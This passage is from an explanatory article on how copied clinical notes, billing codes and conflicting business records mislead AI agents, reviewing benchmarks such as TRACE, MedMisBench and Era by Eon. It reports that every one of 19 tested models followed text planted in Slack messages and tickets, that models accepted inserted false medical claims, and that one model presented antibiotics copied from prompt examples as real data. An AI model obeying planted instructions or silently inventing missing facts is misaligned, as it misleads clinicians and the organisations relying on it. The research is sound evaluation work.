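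The software encourages copying on this scale. Steinkamp and colleagues point out that it requires a new document for every visit and every author, so copying is the easiest way to keep old but still relevant facts in view. Notes that repeat little tend to spread the facts across many documents. A telephone note at Penn contained 42 new words on average, so a reader would need about 12 of them to collect 500 new words. An agent that opens only a few notes may therefore do better with a long, repetitive one.

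### What a default or a copied finding is worth

The weight of a recorded finding depends on how often the same words would appear if it were false. On one hypothetical ward, doctors type their own chest findings. They write "lungs clear" for 80% of patients whose lungs are clear and 4% of those whose lungs are not, so the phrase multiplies the odds of clear lungs by 20. On a second ward, the phrase is already in the template and busy doctors often leave it there. It appears for 98% of patients with clear lungs and 49% of the others, so it only doubles the odds.

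Copied text can also be out of date, since a sentence in today's note may describe last Tuesday. In Oregon, a reviewer checked the copied text in 173 residents' notes against drug charts, X-ray reports and signed orders. The physical examination contained copied text in 76% of the notes, and in 10% it came entirely from another author. One resident copied a statement that there was no new imaging from a note two days old, although the patient had since had two scans or X-rays to check tube positions.

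The reviewer found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. Most errors (61%) were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan didn't mention. Another 28% were statements that contradicted what staff had done, and 11% were statements that were out of date.

These figures do not show that copying caused the errors. The reviewer didn't check typed text for comparison, and some of the missing facts may have been in the typed and templated passages, which were masked during the review. Outdated statements were the only type of error that became more common as the copied share of a note rose, and the correlation was weak (0.22). Still, they are the errors one would most expect from copying, and an agent that assumes everything in a note was current on the date at the top will repeat them.

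### One observation in three notes

Repetition can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the odds that a patient has a condition are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, and that a note suggesting the condition triples them. If three doctors examine the patient independently and each write such a note, the odds become

1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3

which is a probability of 75%. If one doctor examines the patient and two colleagues copy the note, the odds are 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, a probability of 25%. An agent that treats the copies as independent will report 75% when it should report 25%.

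In general, the i-th note R_i multiplies the odds by

P(R_i | condition, earlier notes) / P(R_i | no condition, earlier notes)

When colleagues copy without checking, the sentence reappears whether or not it is true, so this ratio is 1. Many doctors check what they copy at least some of the time. The next table assumes they always keep a true statement and sometimes delete a false one.

| How the second and third notes came about | Each multiplies the odds by | Final probability |
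|---|---|---|
| Copied, nobody checks | 1 | 25% |
| Copied, staff delete 10% of false statements | 1.11 | 29% |
| Copied, staff delete half of false statements | 2 | 57% |
| Written independently | 3 | 75% |

Which row applies depends on the site's recording practice, which an agent can rarely tell from the text alone. Garfinkel had the same difficulty with the clinic folders, where a second note might confirm the first or just repeat it. Different signatures don't prove that two notes are independent. At Penn, 45.9% of the duplicated text matched a note by another author, although shared templates account for some of this.

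Agents will find repeated text in nearly every hospital chart. *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summaries, found repeated sentences in 484 of 500 admissions.

### Diagnoses on the bill

A diagnosis code may also repeat what a doctor's note already says. These codes are labels from a standard list that hospitals and clinics put on their bills. In hospitals, professional coders usually assign them by reading the doctors' notes, so an agent that finds heart failure in both a note and the billing codes has often found the same judgement twice.

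The code can also be more definite than the judgement behind it. Under the official American coding guidelines, if a doctor's diagnosis at the end of a hospital stay is "probable pneumonia", the coder generally enters pneumonia as though it were established. After a clinic visit, the coder should instead enter the symptoms, such as cough and fever. An agent reading the codes could therefore see pneumonia in one record and only a cough in another, even though the two doctors were equally unsure. Practice doesn't always follow the guidelines, which is one reason Song and colleagues did not count a condition that appeared on only one doctor's bill.

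Payment also affects which conditions staff look for and code. Medicare generally pays a hospital a fixed amount for each stay, and the amount depends partly on the coded diagnoses. Staff therefore have more reason to look for and record a complication that moves the patient into a better-paid group than one that doesn't change the bill. The extra codes may be accurate. For example, a patient may really have low sodium that a doctor thinking only about treatment might not have listed. The code then shows that the condition met the billing criteria, but not that any doctor thought it important.

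Clinicians may never record facts that nobody can bill for. In *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies*, N'Diaye, Qiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed five clinicians who treat HIV in South Carolina. The clinicians reported no incentive to record patients' social circumstances, because they can't bill for this information. Five people are too few to show how common this attitude is, but the lack of incentive they describe exists in any clinic that bills by the visit.

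Billing rules also affect the length of notes. In the Oregon outpatient study, notes for visits billed at level 4 were 27.9% longer, after adjustment, than those for visits billed at the cheaper level 3. Some of the difference would come from complicated patients, who take more explaining, but Medicare's rules at the time also required more documentation for higher levels. Medicare relaxed those rules in 2019 and again in 2021. If notes then got shorter, an agent that took long notes as a sign of severe illness could mistake the rule change for an improvement in patients' health.

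For some questions, though, a bill is better evidence than a note. A bill for an operation is strong evidence that the operation took place, because billing for one that never happened would be fraud. It is much weaker evidence that the patient had the disease the surgeon operated to treat.

### What happens when software removes the repeats

A developer might delete a chart's repeated text before the agent reads it, as TRACE, a program from Stanford, does. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that TRACE combines.

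The first uses provenance metadata, stored data on where text came from. Epic's database lists the templates and earlier notes that went into each note, but not which passages came from which source. TRACE therefore compares the note with each listed source. It finds the longest stretch of text they share, repeats the search on either side of it, and ignores matches shorter than 50 characters.

The second method needs no metadata. It splits notes into sentences and paragraphs and counts how often each passage of at least 50 characters appears. TRACE treats a passage as a template if it occurs in the notes of more than five patients, and as copied if it occurs more than once in one patient's notes. Under both methods, TRACE deletes all template text but keeps the first instance of copied text.

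Cahoon and colleagues ran TRACE on all 435,797 notes of 1,000 randomly chosen patients, and it removed 47.3% of the text, or about 220,000 tokens per patient. They estimate that this would save the hospital between $1.0 million and $13.6 million over three years at one query per patient visit, depending on the model. Two physicians reviewed samples of the text that TRACE had marked as template and judged only 0.3% to 6.6% of it to be the note author's own writing.

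How much TRACE removes depends on the site's software. A public database from a Boston hospital has no provenance metadata, so TRACE could use only the second method there and removed 12%. In three groups of Stanford patients, it removed 24% to 31%. The Boston database also covers fewer patients and shorter histories, so there is less repetition to find.

Performance hardly changed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted facts, such as other illnesses, from the notes, its average F-score rose by 0.004 for liver transplant patients and fell by 0.009 for obstetric patients. The predictions were similarly stable. The first three scores in this table again measure how well a model ranks patients with the outcome above those without it, and the last is an F-score.

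| Prediction | Original notes | After TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding after childbirth | 0.747 | 0.751 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days, Stanford | 0.802 | 0.803 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days, Boston | 0.712 | 0.708 |
| Five-year survival after a liver transplant | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Some changes don't show up in the averages. With TRACE, Stanford's model for predicting returns to hospital identified more of the patients who came back but produced more false alarms, while the bleeding model did the opposite. Three of the four predictions used only the most recent 32,000 tokens, so deleting repeats made room for older notes. Their scores therefore combine the effects of less repetition and a longer history.

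The result is good evidence that a hospital can save money by deleting repeats without making such tasks harder. But it provides little evidence about the harm copied errors do. Suppose a doctor records diabetes by mistake and colleagues copy the sentence 19 times. TRACE deletes the 19 copies and keeps the original, so the model finds diabetes either way. The answer key for these facts came from clinicians who had also read the chart, and they might have made the same mistake.

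The test also wouldn't reveal double counting. If a model only has to report whether a chart mentions diabetes, mentions after the first don't change the answer. To measure double counting, researchers could take patients whose true condition they know from another source, give a model either one copy or several copies of a misleading sentence, and compare the probabilities it reports.

Deletion also removes information that these tasks may not test. A treatment plan that doctors copied every day until day 5 looks the same after TRACE as one they copied until day 20, because only the first copy remains. If staff at the site prune their notes, the day a sentence disappears is useful evidence. Cahoon and colleagues also warn that TRACE may remove real examination findings because they use standard wording.

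Liu, a researcher at Australia's national science agency, and two colleagues ran the reverse experiment in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026). They added copied or templated text to the notes of 300 hospital stays until it made up as much as half of the record. Their main model's summaries remained about as good as before. Together with TRACE, this suggests that current language models cope well with repetition alone.

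Simpler systems may have more trouble with repeated text. Weng and colleagues worked on software that recommends ventilator settings every four hours. It uses an older language model to turn each note into a short list of numbers, in which repeated history can obscure what has changed. When they separated old text from new and supplied both, the estimated value of the software's recommendations improved. The estimates come from past records, and the recommendations were not used to set any patient's ventilator. But the approach avoids TRACE's loss of information because it keeps the repeated text under its own heading.

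### False statements in a doctor's style

Repetition matters less than whether a model accepts a false sentence at all. In February 2026, Omar, Sorin and colleagues, many of them at Mount Sinai in New York, published a large test of this in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, physicians took real discharge notes, the summaries doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, and inserted one false recommendation into each. One note, quoted in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. The researchers also used health myths from Reddit and short invented cases. They asked models to identify any incorrect or fabricated medical information.

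Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted the false statement in 46.1% of the discharge notes but only 8.9% of the Reddit posts. Mount Sinai's announcement refers to nine models and more than a million prompts, while Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) and other accounts give 20 models and over 3.4 million prompts.

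The discharge notes and the Reddit posts contained different claims, so comparing them doesn't show that a doctor's style made the models more likely to accept false ones. Cold milk for a sore gullet sounds more reasonable than many internet myths, and the models might have accepted it more often in any style. A better comparison keeps the claim the same and changes the framing. Models accepted more of the false statements in discharge notes when the prompt added that a senior clinician had confirmed the statement, and fewer when it added that many people agreed.

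Many of the models were small or old. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of false statements on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o, released in 2024, accepted 10.6%.

Newer models still have this problem. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on almost 11,000 multiple-choice medical questions. Adding a single false claim in support of a wrong answer cut average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Models changed 51.5% of their previously correct answers, and 69.5% when the claim appeared to come from an authority such as a guideline or discharge note.

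They did much better when the prompt also contained a true statement supporting the right answer, even alongside false claims for all the wrong ones, and abandoned only 18.7% of their correct answers. A chart may not contain such a statement, because a doctor who copies a mistaken sentence doesn't copy a correction with it.

In both studies, a model could in principle have used its medical knowledge to reject the false claims. This is harder when the false claim is about the patient, because general medical knowledge can't show whether a particular person had a stroke in 2019 or reacted to penicillin as a child.

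Liu and colleagues came closer to that situation. They chose a diagnosis that the patient's record did not mention and had a language model add it to one note as an open possibility. Their main summarising model repeated it in 24.6% of its summaries when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. The summaries almost always still described it as a possibility. Standard quality scores did not change noticeably, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would have missed the problem.

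A clinician then reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of the 14 appeared in the summary, and the clinician thought five of those were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

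## Can agents find the record that an organisation actually relies on?

An agent sometimes finds conflicting versions of a fact in two systems and has to choose between them, as with the Madrid patients whose hospital and family doctor listed different drug allergies. A doctor who works there may know which list to trust.

Companies have similar trouble with customer data. A salesperson changes the price of a deal in one system, and a copy in another system keeps the old price. Agents can add to the confusion. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that updates the customer database but fails to add a comment to the support ticket. Staff cope by treating one system as the authority for each kind of fact. IT departments call this the system of record. Staff don't always write down which system it is, and they don't always use the official one, as in the Canadian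 clinics that worked from ghost charts.

This local knowledge can reverse the right answer. Suppose two systems disagree about a price and exactly one of them is right. If system 1 is generally right a share a₁ of the time and system 2 a share a₂, and their errors are independent, the odds in favour of system 1 are

a₁(1 − a₂) : a₂(1 − a₁)

If a company's staff keep system 1 95% accurate and system 2 80% accurate, system 1 is right in 83% of disagreements (odds of 4.75 to 1). At a company where those accuracies are reversed, system 1 is right in 17%. An agent could see the same two conflicting prices at both companies.

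### A fictional company with known facts

Researchers need to know the right answer to test whether an agent chooses well, and companies' sales and support data are usually confidential. In *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) generate fictional companies instead. They work for Eon, which built the benchmark, so they have an interest in making it look useful.

A user specifies a company's industry, size, business model and applications, plus a random seed, a number that makes the program's random choices repeatable. The program creates employees, customers, deals, support tickets, calls and documents in one data structure, the entity graph. Simulators of real products each give access to part of this graph. The simulated Salesforce holds contracts and deals, Zendesk support tickets, Gong recorded sales calls, and Jira engineers' tasks. Agents can read these records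 but not change them.

The program determines the facts (W) before it factors in which applications the company uses, so those applications change only the record (R). For example, if the company has Gong, the calls listed in Salesforce include links to recordings. If it doesn't, the same people hold the same calls at the same times, but the links are missing.

Code computes every answer from the records that agents can reach. In the original benchmark, each question stated its definitions and tie-breaking rule, so that no model would lose marks for not knowing a convention. An audit then checked that an agent could reach the answer. It rejected an early question that required agents to link each call to a member of the customer's staff, using an identifier that the call system doesn't reveal.

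These precautions make the grading fair, but they also put in writing what an employee would have to know. Such questions were easy for the best agents once they could write and run code. The four strongest models answered between 22 and 25 of 27 correctly. For one question, they had to calculate the percentage of customers in each of three size classes who had an urgent ticket still open, which a script can do by matching 250 customers with 3,000 tickets and counting.

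In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) then added eight questions that each depend on a hidden fact. Neither the question nor any document in the company's file store states this fact. The record one would naturally check suggests a different answer, but other records imply the fact. In one case, a salesperson chose "Timing revisit next year" from a fixed list of reasons for losing a deal, but on a recorded call the customer blamed a service outage. Clinicians at Garfinkel's clinic had the same trouble with yes-or-no questions that didn't fit the patient.

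### A contract with a credit of zero

One of the eight questions is about a service credit, a discount that a customer gets when the company fails to provide the promised service. The agent has to find the credit that the customer, Dovewood Analytics, is "actually owed" on its current contract, and give the percentage, the first month and the number of months from then until the contract ends.

| Where the agent looks | What it finds | What it learns |
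|---|---|---|
| The contract in Salesforce | A term from 19 September 2023 to 19 September 2024 and a credit of 0% | The dates, and an answer that the grader counts as wrong |
| A call of 22 August 2024 in Gong | A promise by the salesperson, Ana Dalewick, of five percentage points for each calendar month of the term with an urgent ticket, up to 15, starting from the first such month | The rule |
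| The tickets in Zendesk | Eleven tickets, four of them urgent, which Dovewood opened on 6 December, 1 March, 31 May and 18 September | The four months that qualify |

The credit is therefore 15%, because 4 × 5% = 20% exceeds the 15% cap. It starts in December 2023, and there are 10 months from then through September 2024. An agent that overlooked the cap would answer 20%, and one that counted only the months with urgent tickets would answer four months. The grader accepts an answer only if all three values are right.

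Code wrote this question, not a person or a language model. It searched the finished company for customers with urgent tickets in at least two months of a contract term and took the first in a fixed order. It then added the promise to the end of one of Dovewood's 23 recorded calls and changed nothing else. Before the agent sees the question, the benchmark recomputes the answer from what the simulators serve and drops the question if the two answers differ. With a different seed, the same code chose Swinburn Holdings, whose credit is 15% over 13 months.

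It is debatable whether Dovewood is owed the money. Dalewick admits on the call that the credit isn't in the paperwork yet. At some companies the finance department would honour the promise, and at others only the signed contract would count until a manager approved a change. The simulated company's records don't show which practice applies there, because none of the 40 employees they cover works in finance.

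An agent that readily believes informal remarks also takes a risk. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tested 19 models with text planted in Slack messages, ticket comments, Jira issues and documents, and every model followed at least one piece of planted text. It advises that when such text contradicts the record the company relies on, the agent should follow the record and tell the user about the conflict. A recorded call is harder to tamper with than a Slack message, but the same advice seems sensible for Dovewood. The agent could usefully reply that the contract has no credit, that Dalewick promised one worth 15%, and that someone should check with her. The scoring doesn't allow for this reply, because the agent must give a single percentage and an abstention counts as wrong.

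### What twelve agents found

Gruenbaum and colleagues tested six models, each in two agent programs. Both programs let the model call the company's systems, and one also let it run code. The 12 resulting agents each tried all eight questions three times, and 74 of the 288 attempts were correct.

| Model | Stated rules, with code (of 27) | Hidden facts, without code (of 24) | Hidden facts, with code (of 24) |
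|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 18 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A good score on questions with stated rules does not reliably predict a good score on the other questions. Claude Sonnet 5 did as well as Claude Fable 5.1 on the stated-rule questions but got only a quarter of its attempts right when it had to find a hidden fact. Running code raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the stated-rule questions from 8 to 24 but did not improve its score on the others. An agent can easily read thousands of records with code, but it still has to decide which of them count.

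The eight questions also differed greatly in difficulty:

| What the agent had to work out | What gives the answer away | Correct attempts (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Which contact has left a customer's staff, and when | A remark on a call | 21 |
| Why a customer dropped a planned purchase | A remark on a call | 13 |
| How much a salesperson's open deals are expected to bring in today | The rows of an old report | 12 |
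| What service credit a customer is owed | A remark on a call | 10 |
| Which engineering task a lost deal was waiting for | A remark on a call | 10 |
| Which of two recorded amounts for a deal is in the forecast | A property that names the system of record | 7 |
| Which of several renewal offers a customer signed | The last day on which each offer's price was valid | 1 |
| Which engineer has the most open tasks on the product roadmap | The date when an old Jira project stopped changing | 0 |

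The old report is the most encouraging case. It listed one salesperson's deals with an expected amount for each, but it didn't give the rules for calculating those amounts. The agent had to infer the rules from the rows and apply them to current data. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did this correctly in all 12 of their attempts, and no other model ever did. The best models can evidently learn some local conventions from examples of past work.

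An explicit label also helped, though mainly one model. HubSpot, a second sales database, has a record of the deal with two amounts, and a property on that record labels Salesforce as the system of record. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the question about this deal correctly in all six attempts, while the other models together did so in one of 30.

The two hardest questions have no such label. In one, Jira contains an old roadmap project and a live one, and an agent has to notice that nobody has changed the old one since a certain date. In the other, a customer has received several renewal offers, and only one was still valid on the day the customer signed. The 12 agents tried each question three times, and only one of these 72 attempts was correct. The paper's discussion and conclusion also give 72 attempts, but its abstract and introduction give 84, which doesn't match any part of the experiment.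 The correct answer came from GPT-5.6 Luna and may have been luck, since it was the model's only one in 48 attempts at the eight questions.

### Do agents stop at the first plausible value?

Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest that an agent reads the record named in the question, finds a plausible value and stops. As evidence, they note that the four strongest agents, built on Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged between 7 and 17 tool calls on the two hardest questions and between 17 and 109 on the other six. These agents also never abstained on the two hardest questions, so they apparently did not notice that the choice was difficult.

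The explanation is plausible, but the number of tool calls is weak evidence for it. Each of the two questions needs fewer systems than a question that involves recorded calls, support tickets and contracts, so even a thorough agent might make fewer tool calls. An agent may also have opened every renewal offer and then chosen the wrong one, for example by taking the latest. The result files contain the number of tool calls but not the calls themselves or the answers, so nobody can tell these cases apart. Telling an agent to search longer would help only if it had stopped too early.

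The paper describes the renewal question as a choice among three offers. The four strongest agents made 12 attempts at it and failed every time, whereas picking an offer at random would have been right about four times. Something besides bad luck seems to draw them to the wrong offer.

The answer key may also depend on a reading that sensible people wouldn't share. It assumes that the customer signed the only offer whose price was still valid, but salespeople sometimes honour an expired price to close a deal. Giving the same questions to experienced sales staff would help to settle this. Gruenbaum and colleagues have not measured how well people do, which they list as a limitation.

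All the results come from one fictional company and one seed. With 24 attempts per agent, the best agent's success rate of 75% has a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 88%, and most differences between agents could be due to chance. The team has generated a second company with its own eight questions but has not yet tested any agents on it.

The simulation is probably easier than a real company in some ways. Each promise or complaint appears as a clear statement at the end of an unrelated call, with the same wording in every generated company. Real customers and salespeople are usually vaguer. The simulated systems also agree almost everywhere, because they all draw on one entity graph and the program introduces only a few discrepancies. In a real company, an agent would find many discrepancies and have to work out which ones matter.

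In another way, the simulation is harder than a real job, because the agent has nobody to ask. The paper describes the missing knowledge as a handful of facts that an employee learns in the first weeks. It proposes giving agents a written store of these facts, but does not test this.

### Corrections that reach only some of the records

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), a university team with no stated connection to Eon, found a similar weakness in a different simulated workplace. *MMEnterprise-Bench* contains 30 projects based on public papers and reports, in which fictional colleagues share results, find mistakes and correct them in messages, emails, meeting notes and slides. Nobody deletes the old versions, so the 7,140 records contain both outdated and current values.

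The agents here don't search for themselves. Retrieval software picks 10 or 50 records for each question and passes them to the model in order of date. These are the percentages of correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the ten models:

| Type of question | 10 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|
| Find a value that a record states | 67.5 | 77.6 |
| Decide between sources that conflict | 36.3 | 55.2 |
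| Find the value at an earlier time, or trace its changes | 32.5 | 56.1 |
| Recognise that the records contain no answer | 65.5 | 72.4 |

In one of the failures, a revised memo corrected an interview count from 43 to 34 and added a new row with a count of 23, while an entry in Notion, a note-taking application, still had 32. When asked for the value in the new row, the model answered 34 instead of 23. In another case, a deadline had moved from 1 September to 2 September. The model gave the current deadline correctly, but gave the same date when asked for the deadline before the change. Preferring the latest version is useful for many questions, but it produces the wrong answer when the question is about an earlier version.

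The scores reflect retrieval as well as judgement. The retrieval software found only 41.3% of the necessary records when it returned 10 records and 57.0% when it returned 50, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. This may lower scores more on questions about conflicts, because they tend to involve several records. Across questions with and without conflicts, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 83.3% of those that needed one text record but only 51.5% of those that needed two or more. To isolate judgement, researchers could give the model only the necessary records, and all of them.

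More records also bring more plausible wrong values. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 87.4% of unanswerable questions when it had 10 records, but 74.7% when it had 50. This could be because models are more likely to answer when they find a plausible value, but GPT-5.6 Sol improved with more records, and only 87 questions were unanswerable.

In this workplace, a message or a revised document often shows that a value has changed. The hardest questions in Era by Eon have no such sign, which may be why GPT-5.6 Sol does so much worse there, but the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

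### When a hospital chooses the source in advance

Hospitals also spread each patient's data over several systems, but engineers can decide in advance which one an agent will read. At Keio University Hospital in Tokyo, *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto et al., 2025) connected GPT-4.1 to a database that copies the hospital's records once a day. It used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to call tools. Four tools fetched basic facts about the patient, laboratory results, bacterial cultures and antibiotic treatments, and a fifth calculated kidney function.

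The team tested the system on eight patients who had received the antibiotic vancomycin for a bloodstream infection with resistant bacteria. The model attempted each of six tasks ten times, and the researchers compared its answers with those physicians had extracted from the EHR by hand.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Latest body weight | Correct every time |
| Antibiotics at the start of the intervention | Correct every time |
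| White blood cell count nearest to that date | Wrong in 5 of 10 attempts for one patient, otherwise correct |
| Dates and bacteria of blood cultures | Bacteria correct, but one case included cultures from other samples |
| Kidney function nearest to that date | Correct in all but one case |
| Days on vancomycin after blood cultures became negative | Wrong in all 10 attempts for some patients |

The model always called the right tool, but some of its mistakes came from the period it searched. If the period was too long, the results exceeded the tool's limit, and if it covered only the day of the intervention, it could miss the nearest result. In the vancomycin task, the model also misread the results when it had to identify when the cultures became negative, when the treatment stopped and the number of days between them.

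A worse mistake occurred in one run where the antibiotic data were missing. The model's answer listed two antibiotics as given to the patient, but these appeared in the prompt only as examples of the answer format. A doctor reading the answer would have had no sign that the data were missing.

The near-perfect results on simple tasks show that a model can fetch a fact once somebody has decided where it should look. There was one tool for antibiotics, so the model never had to choose between two medication lists. This design was sensible and is probably one reason the system worked so well. But engineers at another hospital would have to decide again where the model should look, and Masayoshi and colleagues have not yet shown that the system works elsewhere. Eight patients is also a very small sample, and current models would probably count days better than GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025.

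Another Japanese hospital had even more of this work done beforehand. For *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents*, Enda, Saito and colleagues (2026) arranged manuals, fee schedules and guidelines for Hokkaido University Hospital into 7,954 files. Each file answers one question, and each folder has an index. They asked a model 180 questions about these documents. It answered 81.3% correctly when software gave it the ten best search results, and 97.2% when it could search the files itself and run code. Most of the gain came from questions that involved filtering or counting, where accuracy rose from 16.7% to 87.8%.

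This resembles the gain from code on Eon's stated-rule questions. Searching and counting work well when the documents are orderly and the answer is written down. The Hokkaido system did not yet read patient records directly, so the test is little evidence of how it would handle two charts that disagree.

### An assistant that uses a few notes from each chart

A tool that reads real charts has to leave out most of the text, and the notes it uses can determine which version of a fact the doctor sees. An August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated IP Insights, Epic's summarising tool, in a seven-hospital health system. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool produced 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters and used an average of 5.8% of the available notes.

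A low percentage isn't necessarily a fault, although Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking. IP Insights is presumably Inpatient Insights, which analyses recent patient data and highlights important updates, according to Epic's *AI for Clinicians*. A notice to staff at one health system, HMH Maestro (2026), lists three kinds of summary, covering a new patient's story, the notes and recent events. A summary of recent events can omit most old notes, and much of a typical chart is repetition. *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department* suggests that models can pick out the most informative notes. In its blinded comparison, evaluators preferred the model's one-line summary in 50.5% of cases and the physician's in 38.4%.

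The average also doesn't show which notes the tool skipped. Skipping 94% of the notes is harmless if they repeat what's in the other 6%, but dangerous if one of them corrects a mistaken diagnosis. To test whether the tool misses important notes, researchers could list the facts a doctor needs about each patient, mark the notes that contain them, and check how many of those notes the tool used.

The summaries also contained many apparent errors. An automatic detector broke 671 of the summaries into 40,452 small claims and flagged 11.79% as hallucinations. This isn't enough to support Yesil Science's conclusion that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight facts, because the detector makes mistakes. Its labels matched physicians' labels on 96.95% of claims in a validation set. If all its mistakes were false alarms, the true rate would be about 8.7%, and if they were all missed errors, it would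 be about 14.8%. Even this range is uncertain, because the validation set contained only five summaries. Such detectors can also raise many false alarms, as the automated judge at Duke did.

Doctors who ask for a summary twice may also get different summaries. Of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, only 37.9% had the same meaning. Two summaries can differ without contradicting each other, for instance if one leaves out a minor illness. But if a chart contains two versions of a fact, each summary could include a different version.

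An assistant could regularly pick an outdated version of a fact without attracting many complaints. In the survey that accompanied the evaluation, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little checking. At the European hospital that Yuksel describes, feedback fell when the assistant went from a pilot with 28 physicians to routine use throughout the hospital.

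## How can an evaluation measure the effect of a site's record-keeping?

To measure how a site's record-keeping affects an agent, evaluators need records from sites that keep them differently, and a source other than those records for the facts of each case. Many benchmarks for medical agents provide neither.

### Many benchmarks, one Boston hospital

Few hospitals let outsiders see real charts, so researchers tend to use the same records. A common source is MIMIC-IV, a collection of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a large teaching hospital in Boston. It also supplied the coronary patients in the experiment on missing tests. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) takes all its patients from that hospital, from roughly 2008 to 2019, and warns that results may not carry over to community hospitals or other countries. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) also uses MIMIC-IV, and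 its table of earlier benchmarks includes several more that do, along with two based on Stanford's records.

An agent that does well on these benchmarks has shown that it can read one hospital's charts. *ClinLens* (2026) also draws on MIMIC-IV and acknowledges that it inherits the database's biases in documentation and missing entries. Even a test of generalisation can use data from the same hospital. *EHR-R1* (2025) trained a model on MIMIC-IV and used a second benchmark, also drawn from MIMIC-IV, to test whether the model could handle differently prepared data and different tasks.

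De-identification also removes some local detail from public data. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* used notes that still contained names, because staff may refer to a care home only by its name. If a note says that a patient came from "Maple Court", an agent has to know or find out what Maple Court is, and a test on de-identified notes can't show whether the agent would do that.

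Newer benchmarks use a wider range of material. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 75 tasks, of which 24 use data from the Boston hospital and six use Stanford's patient records. Most of the others involve scans or tissue slides from elsewhere. In eight of the Boston tasks, the agent has to find errors that the researchers planted in the hospital's tables, such as impossible values and contradictory entries. An agent passes one of these tasks only if it finds every planted error, and the best agent passed four of the eight. The answer key is reliable because the researchers know which errors they planted. But they used one procedure for adding errors to one hospital's tables, so the scores are weak evidence of how well an agent would do at a hospital whose staff make different mistakes.

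*χ-Bench* (2026), by Chen, Metelski and colleagues, includes missing paperwork in its tests of administrative work in American health insurance, which use invented patients. In 25 of its 75 tasks, the agent prepares a request for an insurer to approve a treatment. In 17 of these, a required document is missing or inadequate, or the chart lacks necessary evidence. The agent can look up what each request needs in a handbook of 1,290 documents, whereas a real ward has no written list of the facts its nurses usually leave out.

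In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) generated 1,268 fictional patients from medical exam questions and similar teaching material. They settled each patient's diagnoses and findings before a language model wrote the connecting story, so they know the facts independently of the chart. The charts look realistic enough that ten physicians, each judging five real and five synthetic charts, classified them correctly only 53% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. But the benchmark doesn't explicitly simulate missing entries, contradictions or documentation errors, so it can't yet measure how well an agent handles them.

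### When the answers come from the chart

If an evaluation's answer key comes from the same record that the agent reads, the key has the same gaps. An agent can then score well and still be wrong about the patient, like the one that copies out the allergy field. Such a key can also rank agents in the wrong order.

At the site described earlier, staff record a condition for only half of the people who have it. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the condition, and 50 of those have an entry in the diagnosis list. One agent copies the list. Another also reads prescriptions and correctly identifies 30 of the 50 patients whose condition was not recorded.

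| Agent | Patients it reports | Accuracy against the chart | Accuracy against the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the diagnosis list | 50 | 100% | 95% |
| Also reads prescriptions | 80 | 97% | 98% |

The chart-based key counts the 30 extra patients as mistakes, so a hospital that relied on it would choose the worse agent. Park and colleagues make the related point that, in benchmarks built on real charts, nobody can distinguish a model's failure from an incomplete record.

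In one of HealthAgentBench's scan-reading tasks, for example, the answer key for each chest scan comes from the radiologist's report. An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 got five of six findings right on one scan but said there was no hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up through the diaphragm. The report listed one, so the agent failed the task. The agent may have missed the hernia, or the report may have been wrong. HealthAgentBench says that only an independent clinical review could settle it.

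Chen and colleagues deliberately tied their answer key to the chart by keeping a case only if the chart and the grading criteria implied each other. This is fair to the agents because they can't lose marks for facts they had no way to find, but it also excludes cases where the chart is misleading.

Evaluators who want to know whether an agent is right about the case have to get the facts elsewhere. Scout's graders were physicians who knew the patients, and police inspectors listen to the original phone calls. Other sources have their own weaknesses:

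| Source | What the evaluators do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | Sit in on consultations and note what patients say and what doctors do | Doctors may write fuller notes when someone is watching |
| Patient interviews | Ask patients which drugs they take and how they have reacted to them | Patients forget, or repeat what a doctor once told them |
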